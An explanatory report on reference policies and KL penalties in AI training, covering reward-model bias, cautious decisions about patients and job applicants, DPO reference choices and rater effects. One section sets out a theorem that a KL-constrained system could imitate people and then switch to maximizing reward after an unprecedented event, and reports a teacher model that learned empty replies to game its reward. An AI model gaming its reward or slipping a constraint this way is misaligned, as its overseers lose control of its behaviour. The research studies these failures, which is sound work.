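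Reward models can also score the same answer differently depending on who is asking. Demir and colleagues gave one reward model identical answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in a mention of race or gender. The answer scored higher with the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and with the male prompt in 74%. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases, but a constant difference between prompts doesn't affect training that compares answers to the same prompt. Answers also gained about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender when the reward model scored them with the prompt they were generated for. This smaller effect does influence training, because it rewards a model for tailoring its answers to race or gender even if the request has nothing to do with either.

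Demir and colleagues started with a small language model fine-tuned on conversations that never mentioned people. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful, but it also widened the differences between its answers to the two groups. Their own training methods slowed the widening but didn't stop it. The training included a KL penalty with a β of only 0.001. A much stronger penalty would presumably have kept the model closer to its starting point, which treated the groups more evenly but was less helpful. The reference policy was less skewed than the reward, so staying close to what was familiar would have offered some protection against the skew.

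### The same benefit with unequal records

The problem is simpler in decisions about people. Suppose a hospital can keep patients on its default treatment, whose value it knows precisely, or switch them to a new one that improves the average outcome by 0.05 in every group. It has 10,000 records of the new treatment for one group of patients and 100 for another, and the average gain is exactly 0.05 in both sets of records. The penalty is again 1 divided by the square root of the number of records.

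| Group | Records | Estimated gain | Penalty | Cautious gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | **0.04** | New treatment |
| Smaller | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **−0.05** | Default |

Only the larger group gets the better treatment, even though the data are accurate and the treatment works equally well for everyone. The smaller group would need more than 400 records to qualify, and without a deliberate trial it stays at 100. Unlike the differences in sepsis care, this difference doesn't depend on how doctors treated each group in the past or on what they left out of the records.

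The result also depends on exempting the default from the penalty. If the penalty applied to the default too, and the hospital had only 100 records of each option for the smaller group, both options would lose 0.10 and the new treatment would win.

Pooling the two groups' records would lower the penalty to about 0.01, with 10,100 records, and everyone would get the treatment, but it could also hide harm to the smaller group. If the treatment made outcomes worse by 0.05 in that group, the pooled estimate would fall only from 0.050 to 0.049, and the program would still treat everyone. Separate counts would protect the smaller group from that harm.

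Caution therefore protects a small group if the new treatment is worse for it and withholds a benefit if the treatment is better, and 100 records can't establish with much confidence which is true. If each outcome is either a success or a failure, the group's estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.05. The table shows how often the program would then choose the new treatment for the smaller group, using only that group's records.

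| True effect in the smaller group | Without a penalty | With a penalty of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.05 | 84% | 16% |
| Loss of 0.05 | 16% | 0.1% |

The penalty almost eliminates harmful choices, but it also blocks most of the beneficial ones. If a gain and a loss are equally likely beforehand, the penalty is worth having only if a harmful choice is more than about four times as bad as a missed benefit. That could be true of a drug with irreversible side effects, but it is unlikely to be true of a new appointment reminder. Somebody has to decide how the two mistakes compare, because the number of records doesn't determine that.

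If doctors developed the default treatment mainly for the larger group, it may work badly for the smaller one, and a conservative optimizer will keep those patients on it.

### Rewarding uncertainty in hiring

Employers face a similar choice when they decide whom to interview, because they have more experience with some kinds of applicants than with others. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) studied résumé screening for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared a conventional algorithm, which picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, with one that adds a bonus for applicants whose prospects are harder to predict from past data.

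Both algorithms picked applicants with higher hiring rates than the company's existing process did. Because the conventional one relied only on past data, it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the company had. The one with the bonus selected a more diverse group than the company had, so increasing diversity didn't require accepting a lower hiring rate.

This test compares ignoring uncertainty with rewarding it (optimism), so it doesn't show what happens when a screener penalizes uncertainty (pessimism). Subtracting the uncertainty margin would favor applicants with well-documented backgrounds instead, but the effect could be larger or smaller. The test also defines success as being hired by the company, so the measure reflects any bias in the company's hiring decisions.

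Optimism is easier to justify in hiring than in medicine. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant takes a few hours and produces a new record, while trying a poorly documented treatment could kill the patient.

### Putting the margin on the gap between groups

Designers can also apply caution to inequality. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that keeps the difference between groups' average outcomes within a chosen tolerance. Because the true outcomes are uncertain, the method calculates the largest plausible gap by subtracting the lowest plausible outcome for one group from the highest plausible outcome for the other. It does this in both directions and allows only policies that keep the gap within the tolerance for every pair of groups and every task. If the data are too poor, it falls back on a starting policy that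 designers know to be fair.

Song and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method never exceeds the tolerance while it learns. The proof assumes that designers have a fair starting policy and know how large its gap is, which may be hard to establish for a small group. The first experiment used a simple simulation with two groups and two related tasks, not decisions about real people. An earlier method that enforced fairness on only one task produced large gaps on the other, while the new method kept both within bounds and still achieved high returns on the first.

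The hospital example shows what such a rule can cost. Suppose the default gives both groups an average outcome of 0.60, and the hospital will accept a gap of at most 0.04. If each group must receive a single treatment, there are four possible policies:

| Who gets the new treatment | Largest plausible gap | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | Yes |
| Larger group only | 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06 | No |
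| Smaller group only | 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 | No |
| Both groups | 0.75 − 0.64 = 0.11 | No |

The hospital has too few records of the smaller group to rule out a large gap between the groups, so only the default passes the rule. This removes the inequality by withholding the treatment from the larger group as well. The rule even rejects treating both groups, although that would help them equally.

Randomizing makes the rule less wasteful. If the hospital gives the new treatment to 36% of each group, chosen at random, the largest plausible gap shrinks in proportion, from 0.11 to 0.04, and the policy passes. Randomizing also adds records for the smaller group. Once that group has about 1,100 records, its margin is small enough for the hospital to treat everyone. A program that learns only from a fixed record would have to stop at 36%.

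## What happens in situations the data do not cover?

A hospital's records have no entries for many situations that its doctors will eventually face. Most cautious systems use a model fitted to the records instead of the records themselves, and the model gives an answer for every situation, including new ones. A penalty for departing from the model therefore applies even when nothing in the records supports its answer.

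*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) analyzes a simple case in which the guess is easy to see. The fitted policy is a weighted average of the expert's recorded choices in a situation and a fixed prior distribution. The weight on the recorded choices is:

number of visits / (number of visits + number of possible actions)

With five possible actions, the recorded choices get 95% of the weight after 95 visits to a situation and half of it after five. With no visits, the policy is the prior, which designers can at least inspect. A neural network also produces behavior where it has no data, but nobody chose that behavior. Its predictions of what the people in the record would do may be far too confident, or they may allow almost any action.

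### Too much certainty away from the demonstrations

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studies simulated robots that start with a few expert demonstrations and then practice on their own. During practice, a KL penalty discourages the robot from departing from a reference policy fitted to the demonstrations. In each situation, the reference policy is a bell curve over possible movements. Its mean is the best guess at what the expert would do, and its variance should reflect how uncertain that guess is.

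Rudner and colleagues found that the curve was narrow where there were no demonstrations, although it ought to be wide there. In a task where a robotic hand opens a door, the variance was small along the demonstrated movements and fell almost to zero away from them. Standard training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, and its objective does not reward a wide curve elsewhere.

A narrow curve makes the penalty enormous. The part that depends on the distance between the two policies is:

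(difference between their means)² / (2 × reference variance)

If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 when the variance is 0.25, but 50 when the variance is 0.0025. The penalty's corrections during training grow by the same factor, so they pull the robot strongly toward the reference policy's guess in exactly the situations where no data support that guess.

To isolate the effect, the researchers took a reference policy whose means achieved 60% of the best possible performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalties and corrections grew very large, training became unstable and the robots' returns fell. Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem, because the variance must be larger away from the data for the penalty to weaken there. Ensembles of networks didn't fully prevent the collapse either.

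Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions from the similarity between a new situation and the recorded ones. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and large far from them. With this reference policy, the robotic hand learned to open the door 90% of the time within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the previous leading method, needed four times as many. In another test on the same task, the reference policies had the same means but different variances. The success rate was nearly 100% with the Gaussian process variances and at most 20% with variances from ensembles and other neural networks. This is strong evidence that the variance was the problem, at least on this task.

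With 15,000 data points, the remedy lengthened each round of training from 12 seconds to 46.5. Designers also have to choose the similarity formula, and Rudner and colleagues used a different one for walking robots than for the hand. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes another way to use a few imperfect demonstrations, which is to follow them selectively, according to their estimated performance.

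Loosening the penalty in unfamiliar situations makes sense for a simulated robot, which can learn from a failed movement. It is dangerous when a mistake could be irreversible, because it gives the optimizer the most freedom where nobody has shown what is safe.

### Staying close to an imitator but not to people

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a reference policy that is a Bayesian imitator. It combines many hypotheses about how trusted people behave, weighting each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. In a new situation, it can't rule much out, so it gives some probability to actions that the people would never take.

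Even if the KL divergences from the doctors to the imitator and from a system to the imitator are both small, the divergence from the system to the doctors can be large. Suppose doctors never take action X, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the doctors to the imitator is only about 0.01, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. A system that copies the imitator exactly incurs no KL penalty, but its divergence to the doctors is infinite because it sometimes takes action X, which they never do.

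Fitting a model to a record controls only the divergence from the people to the model. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that an agent can't calculate its divergence in the other direction without access to the expert's policy. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies imitation measured in that other direction, but it assumes that the divergence is finite for every candidate policy. This excludes any candidate that would do something the teacher never does, and a hospital couldn't verify from its records that a candidate meets this condition.

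Without further optimization, an imitator would take action X only 1% of the time. The problem comes from optimization. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes KL-regularized training as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. If X scored 1 point higher than the alternatives and β were 0.1, its probability would rise from 1% to 99.6%.

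### Unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could generate the recorded behavior. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, so simpler explanations start with more weight. This method, called Solomonoff induction, requires more computation than any real machine could perform.

The proof compares pairs of programs:

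- The first program predicts the trusted people's behavior.
- The second makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on acts to maximize the reward.
- Until that event, the data fit both programs equally well, so their relative weights depend only on how much longer the second program is.

In a hospital, the event might be the first day with more than 1,000 patients. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the second program has 2^-100 times the weight of the first. But the KL penalty depends on the natural logarithm of that ratio, so a system that switches to maximizing the reward once the event happens adds no more than about 69 to the total KL divergence. Over 10,000 actions, that is about 0.007 per action. With β at 0.5, the switch would be worthwhile if it raised the average reward by more than about 0.0035 per action.

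According to the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum expected reward while staying within a certain KL divergence of the imitator. This limit depends on the length of the shortest descriptions of the goal, the event and a number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. That number might need a long description, but a slightly lower target could shorten it. The limit doesn't depend on how long the system runs or how safely the people in the record behaved. A system could therefore imitate them for years and still have enough KL divergence left to switch to pursuing reward.

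A KL penalty can fail if near-maximal reward is harmful, the system is capable enough to find a strategy that achieves it, and the KL limit is loose enough to allow that strategy. A tight enough limit on the total divergence over the system's lifetime would block that strategy, but would also leave less room for useful improvement.

More data would help only by including more of the simple events. The proof works with any event that hasn't happened yet, so the required KL divergence rises only as the simplest remaining event becomes harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, and so much more slowly than count-based margins shrink. One reason is that each new time step is itself unprecedented, and some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions.

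Changing the measure of distance could make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, which is based on the absolute differences between the probabilities two policies give to actions. Under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference policy imitates the trusted people perfectly. A KL penalty at least rules out any action that the reference policy never takes.

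### A language model that learned to stay silent

The researchers tested parts of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model that was nearly state of the art at predicting text. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning played the teacher. For each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a separate program's rating of how positive the reply's tone was. The original Mixtral was the reference policy, and the total KL divergence from it was capped at 10 or 20 per conversation.

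With a KL cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also gave empty replies, each of which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The conversation had a fixed length, so shorter turns left room for more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came early, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicted more silence, and continuing added very little. With a cap of 10, the teacher moved in the same direction but was less successful.

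A KL cap of 10 nats lets a system always do something that the reference policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behavior than its KL divergence from Mixtral suggested.

Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the conversations and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the model with a cap of 20 in 88.7% of comparisons, and above the model with a cap of 10 in 84.7%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations at a cap of 20, empty replies became more frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. They recommend that developers watch the total divergence, because the average can be low even when a single large change affects everything after it.

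Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and it didn't confirm that nearly optimal strategies tend to be simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The evidence comes from three training runs at each cap. They discarded a fourth run at the lower cap because that teacher had learned to earn much less reward. They enforced the cap through the policy's design because they couldn't get the usual fixed penalty to work well.

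Informal replies have mostly discussed what a KL penalty can restrain. One commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argues that the penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model could justify an egregious exploit in beautiful prose. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests also checking whether a high-level summary of the output looks normal, but notes that the idea would need testing.

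The abstract of the paper's conference version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), describes all current cutting-edge language models as KL-regularized. That description is now too broad. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), many developers drop the KL term for efficiency when they train models on tasks with automatically checkable answers. *GUI-Libra* keeps the term for agents that operate graphical interfaces, because a demonstration confirms that one action was right but doesn't show that the alternatives were wrong. Dropping the KL term doesn't fix the weakness in the theorem, since it removes the constraint altogether.

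### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, which comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a group of the most plausible models of the person it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the group assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the person what to do. Suppose three models are plausible:

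| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | **60%** |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the models equally would choose C 30% of the time. The cautious imitator chooses it 10% of the time and usually asks for help instead. If all three models agreed, it would never ask.

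As long as the correct model is in the group, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A limit on a system's KL divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the person. A low threshold for membership makes it likely that the correct model stays in the group. If that model starts with 1% of the weight and the threshold is 0.0001, the chance that it ever drops out is at most 1%.

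A lower threshold admits more models, so the models disagree more often and the system asks for help more often. The 2021 paper proves that the probability of asking approaches zero over time, but the bound is very loose. With two possible actions and the numbers above, a system could ask for help a tenth of the time for about 5 × 10^18 steps without exceeding the bound.

The imitator did much better in a toy example, where it learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients. It considered about half a million models and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. About three-eighths of those steps involved a client's request, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of requests. No client quit in 20 runs. But the example was built so that the correct model was among those the imitator considered, which, according to the paper, is often unrealistic for a real person.

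A 2021 forum discussion, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, was also mainly about the number of questions. One commenter imagined many models that fit the data equally well, with a different one disagreeing at each decision. The imitator would then have to ask every time, which could mean an enormous number of questions if the correct model started with a tiny weight. One of the paper's authors agreed about the worst case but thought it implausible, because real observations would rule out many wrong models at once, at least early on. Another commenter sketched a rule that asks less often by ignoring disagreements from models with little combined weight. The rule would require designers to know how much weight the dangerous models could have, which the commenter admitted is hard to determine.

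Cohen and colleagues proposed this imitator as a reference policy but couldn't test it, because nobody had a practical way to build it at the time. They suggest that an ensemble might approximate the group of plausible models, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible. The robot experiments support their reluctance, since the ensembles' uncertainty estimates were still too low away from the data.

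Later work also studies when a system should ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) analyzes settings where mistakes can't be undone. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), a program starts by copying recorded choices, then asks an expert about selected situations and adds the answers to its data.

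Even a perfect version would limit what a system can achieve. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this, and say they are aiming for decently superhuman performance without catastrophe rather than the best possible performance. The system would also have to wait whenever it asked for help, and someone would have to be available to answer. The imitator learns from each answer, so that person would help determine what it later treats as familiar.

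## How much do outcomes change when the reference data change?

A conservative optimizer's reference depends on people's choices, such as which model to stay close to, which text to count as good, and whose ratings to collect. Researchers have changed each of these while keeping most of the training fixed. Results usually moved by several points, but the scores can't be compared across studies because the studies measured different things.

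### How Direct Preference Optimization uses a reference

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combined reward modeling and KL-penalized training in a single step. They took the exact solution to the KL objective and solved it for the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

In DPO, an answer has a high implied reward if the model is more likely to give it than the reference policy is. The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The implied reward also includes a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO adjusts the model until the differences in implied reward predict which answers people preferred.

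Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and people prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons. With β at 1, the exact solution multiplies the reference's odds of A by 3. If the reference gives the answers equal probability, the trained model produces A 75% of the time. If the reference gives A only 2%, the trained model produces it about 6% of the time, although people's preferences are the same. With β at 0.1, the solution multiplies the odds by about 59,000, and the model nearly always produces A in both cases.

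### Swapping the reference policy

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same 64,000 comparisons. They used three reference policies for each: the model's own starting version and two stronger models, Mistral-v0.2 and the much larger Llama 3 70B. They scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own answers, with a correction for length.

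| Model trained | Before training | Own starting version as reference | Mistral-v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 | **20.25** | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | **11.17** |

These are the best scores across several values of β. Llama 3 scored 34.40 on its own and Mistral-v0.2 scored 20.55, yet Llama 3 was the worst of the three references for the Mistral model. Tulu 2's score fell slightly when it was trained with Mistral-v0.2 as the reference. The best reference for each model came from a related family, so Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model in training. That is plausible, but four pairings are too few to establish it.

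The choice of reference mattered more when the penalty was stronger, as the formula implies. With β at 0.1, the Mistral model scored between 10.99 and 19.58 depending on the reference. With β at 0.01, the range was only 15.37 to 17.18.

Some of the benefit of a stronger reference may come from imitating it. The Mistral model's best score, 20.25, is no higher than the reference's own. The model scored 18.74 even with β at 10, where training needs to improve only slightly on the reference's ranking of each pair. A developer who already has the stronger model might do just as well using it directly.

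The results were also sensitive to β. *Direct Preference Optimization* had reported good performance with almost no tuning. Liu and colleagues found that the Mistral model, with its own starting version as the reference, did best with β at 0.01, a tenth of the value used in two earlier projects. Halving β to 0.005 lowered Mistral's score from 16.25 to 12.36 and made Tulu 2's output degenerate. Liu and colleagues didn't test larger models or use human judges, so the effect could be different in those settings.

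### When the reference ranks the worse answer higher

DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, which can weaken training on the pairs that most need correction. Suppose the reference model makes the answer people rejected 20 times as likely as the one they preferred, and some training lowers that ratio to 2.7. The ranking is still wrong, but the model has improved so much on the reference that, with β at 1, the training signal is only 12% of its maximum strength. Without the reference, it would be 73%.

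Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, found that even a reference that had already gone through preference training ranked the rejected answer higher in about 45% of pairs. Their method treats the reference as neutral on those pairs and leaves DPO unchanged on the rest. With the same starting model and settings, their method produced a model that ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for ordinary DPO.

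They also tested a better reference, a model of the same architecture that had already gone through preference training. Replacing it with the usual starting model lowered the average of four scores for Llama 3 models by 4.1 points. The full method beat ordinary DPO by 8.9 points, so the choice of reference accounts for nearly half of the gain.

The change to the formula adds almost no training time, but it removes the reference's influence where the reference and the ratings differ. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify the error if the rating is wrong and the reference is right. A developer who uses the reference to guard against bad ratings would lose some of that protection.

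### Changing the text that defines quality

The reference text in a quality filter affects a model earlier, by determining which pages the model learns from. *DataComp-LM* (2024) isolated this effect using a simple classifier of the same kind as GPT-3's. The researchers changed only the classifier's examples of good text, kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages each time, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The score below covers 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

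| Examples of good text | Score |
|---|---|
| Instruction-style data and popular explanations from a Reddit forum | **41.0** |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, similar to GPT-3's mix | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 |

Scores varied by 6.3 points across the sets of reference examples. Keeping 20% of pages instead of 10% lowered the best score by only 2.3 points, so the choice of examples mattered more than the choice between those two cutoffs. The examples that produced the best score are mostly responses to requests and plain explanations, which may have helped on question-answering tests. If so, the filter improves results on those tests but is no better at identifying good writing in general.

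The researchers say that they couldn't sufficiently explore how much scores vary between training runs, so the one-point gap between Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages may not mean much. The scores also don't show whose writing the filter kept, and older quality filters favored some groups' writing over others'. The researchers also didn't measure how much a later KL penalty would preserve the differences in a finished assistant.

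### Changing the people who rate answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the ratings but not the reference policy. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

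The differences between groups were consistent but modest:

- Training on liberals' ratings gave scores for emotional awareness 4.9 points higher than training on conservatives' ratings.
- Training on White participants' ratings gave scores for emotional awareness 4.6 points higher than training on Black participants' ratings.
- Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 3.5 points lower than training on men's ratings.

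In all three cases, the group that had judged the original responses more harshly produced the model with the higher score. But GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, so the result doesn't show that one group's judgment is more accurate. If GPT-4o-mini's standards are closer to one group's, it will give a higher score to the model trained on that group's ratings.

How disagreement between raters was handled had a larger effect. People gave different ratings to the same response about 85% of the time. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, training on the majority's rating lowered it by 15.8, and training only on the responses on which everyone agreed lowered it by 3.9.

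The amount of data may explain part of this, since requiring full agreement would discard most of the responses. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because averaging the ratings and picking one person's rating both leave a single rating per response, but averaging lowered toxicity by 22.9 points and picking one rating by 14.6. An average keeps some information about the people who disagreed.

The rating scale also affected the results. A five-point scale lowered toxicity by 24.2 points and a two-point scale by 19.8, a larger difference than the one between women's and men's ratings. A developer could therefore recruit a balanced group of raters and still lose much of what they said by making the seemingly technical choice of a two-point scale.

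### Changing which answers people compare

A reward model's ranking can change even if the raters and their opinions stay the same. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard reward training acts like a voting rule called the Borda count. In an idealized setting with unlimited data, this training ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

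Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A ranks first. A developer then adds C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. The 60% still like A best, the other 40% like A least, and everyone prefers B to C.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the makeup of a comparison dataset can affect the reward in this way. If the developer reduced each comparison to its majority winner before training, A would win both of its comparisons and still rank first. But that would discard the size of each majority, and in the toxicity experiment, majority voting did worse than keeping every rating.

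### Preference collapse

Dropping the penalty for leaving the reference might avoid these problems, but it could also erase minority preferences, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows. If 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B, an accurate reward model gives A a slightly higher reward. A system that maximizes this reward perfectly, with no penalty, always gives A, so its answers don't reflect the preferences of the 49%.

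Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues use the term for a related problem that occurs with the penalty in place, when a lopsided reference outweighs people's preferences. The table applies the KL formula to the 51–49 split and shows how often the trained model would give A.

| Reference probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
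| 10% | 10% | 14% | 86% | 100% |
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 99.8% | 100% |

The result matches people's preferences only when the reference is even and β is 1. Otherwise, a strong penalty preserves the preference in the reference, and a weak one exaggerates the majority's preference. No single β gives 51% in every row.

Real references often assign very different probabilities to two answers. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two language models, one answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. This may be due more to the answers' length than to their content, because a longer answer's probability is the product of more terms and so tends to be lower.

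Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with one that discourages the model from concentrating on a few answers. In theory, the model then gives each answer as often as the reward model implies people prefer it. But this also gives some probability to every meaningless string of text, and these vastly outnumber sensible answers. The practical version therefore applies the new penalty only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference and keeps a KL penalty for the rest, so the reference still determines which answers count as normal.

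On Llama-2-7B, this method reduced a measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. With β at 0.1, the version that matched preferences best also produced longer answers, at 256 tokens compared with 131 for standard training. Matching people's preferences makes sense for questions of taste, but it isn't always desirable. If 10% of people prefer a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, a model shouldn't give that answer 10% of the time.

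### Training without a reference

Several methods learn from comparisons without a reference policy. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores from Yuan and colleagues for three of these methods and three that use a reference. The "base" models had gone through only supervised fine-tuning before this stage, while the "instruct" models were their developers' finished versions.

| Method | Reference | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
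|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO | Updated during training | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | Neutral where it favors the rejected answer | **32.8** | **38.9** | **34.7** | **49.5** |
| SimPO | None | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| CPO | None | 13.1 | 34.9 | 22.3 | 38.1 |
| SLiC-HF | None | 11.6 | 32.4 | 19.8 | 36.7 |

SimPO beat DPO in every column, while CPO and SLiC-HF did worse than DPO in every column, so dropping the reference doesn't reliably help or hurt. Methods without a reference need some other restraint. SimPO, for example, adjusts for answer length and sets a target for how far the preferred answer should score above the rejected one.

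Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test by removing the reference from DPO's formula without adding another safeguard. With the best β for each version, the score fell from 16.25 to 12.84, and the answers became about twice as long. ORPO, another method without a reference, had outscored an earlier DPO model with a poorly chosen β, but Liu and colleagues found that DPO with a tuned β beat ORPO. Some claims about the value of a reference may therefore reflect how carefully researchers tuned the penalty.

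The starting model matters even when no formula includes a reference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. If the starting model gives an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts and training samples eight answers to a prompt, there is a 0.8% chance that the excellent answer will be among them. Until it appears, the model can't be rewarded for it. Methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons have a similar limit, because the model's behavior on other prompts depends partly on what it learned before.

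Recent training methods don't all use a reference model. Yuan and colleagues describe DPO, which does, as the de facto standard for training on existing comparisons. *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write useful peer-review comments, uses DPO with the fine-tuned starting model as a fixed reference and adds a small term that directly raises the probability of the preferred comments. But *GUI-Libra* reported that many developers drop the KL term when they train on tasks with automatically checkable answers. These examples come from published research and don't establish what the largest AI companies did for their 2026 models.

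### Reweighting the records

If a reference dataset underrepresents some kinds of behavior, developers can give more weight to the records that show them. Under a KL penalty, this directly raises the probability of those behaviors after training. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, an answer with a 2% share of the reference data and a reward advantage of 1 rose to about 13%. If each of its entries counted five times, its share would be about 9%, and its probability after training would be about 43%.

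Giving a smaller group more weight increases random error. In the earlier hospital example, 10,000 records came from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one. To give the groups equal influence on a pooled average, the hospital would have to count each of the smaller group's records 100 times. If individual outcomes vary equally in both groups, the average would then be only about as precise as one based on 396 equally weighted records. The smaller group would still have only 100 real records, so a program that treated the weights as extra patients would greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its results for that group.

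*DataComp-LM* shows that giving trusted sources a larger share can also make results worse. The researchers replaced a third of each web dataset with text from Wikipedia, books and other curated sources. This raised the score by 2.2 points for C4, the collection whose word list removed so much African American English, but lowered it by 1.2 points for the best filtered dataset. Curated text may improve a poor dataset but be worse than the text it replaces in a good one.

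### Using several references

A system can also stay close to more than one reference policy, and the result depends on how designers combine them. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and one reference gives the first answer a probability of 2% while another gives it 50%. If designers average the two probabilities, the combined reference gives that answer 26%. If they average the two KL penalties instead, the effect is the same as using a single reference that gives it 12.5%.

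The two methods differ most when one reference never gives the answer. Averaging the probabilities still allows the answer if any other reference gives it, while averaging the penalties rules it out. Averaging probabilities therefore suits a designer who wants to include a neglected group's habits, and averaging penalties suits one who wants to exclude anything that any of the groups would never do.

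Raheja and Pochhi mention a method that averages over several references, but they don't report results for it. Each additional reference adds computation because it has to calculate a probability for every training answer. The experiments with swapped references are also a reason for caution, since an unsuitable reference made Tulu 2 worse than it had been before training.

TR-DPO updates the reference as the model improves. It outscored ordinary DPO in all four columns of the table above. However, each update weakens the connection to the original data. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 2%, its reward advantage is 1 and β is 0.5. If the trained model becomes the new reference after each round, the answer's probability rises to 13%, 53% and then 89%. Each round's penalty measures only the latest step, so designers who want to keep the model near the original data also have to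 track its total distance from them.

### Choosing a better baseline

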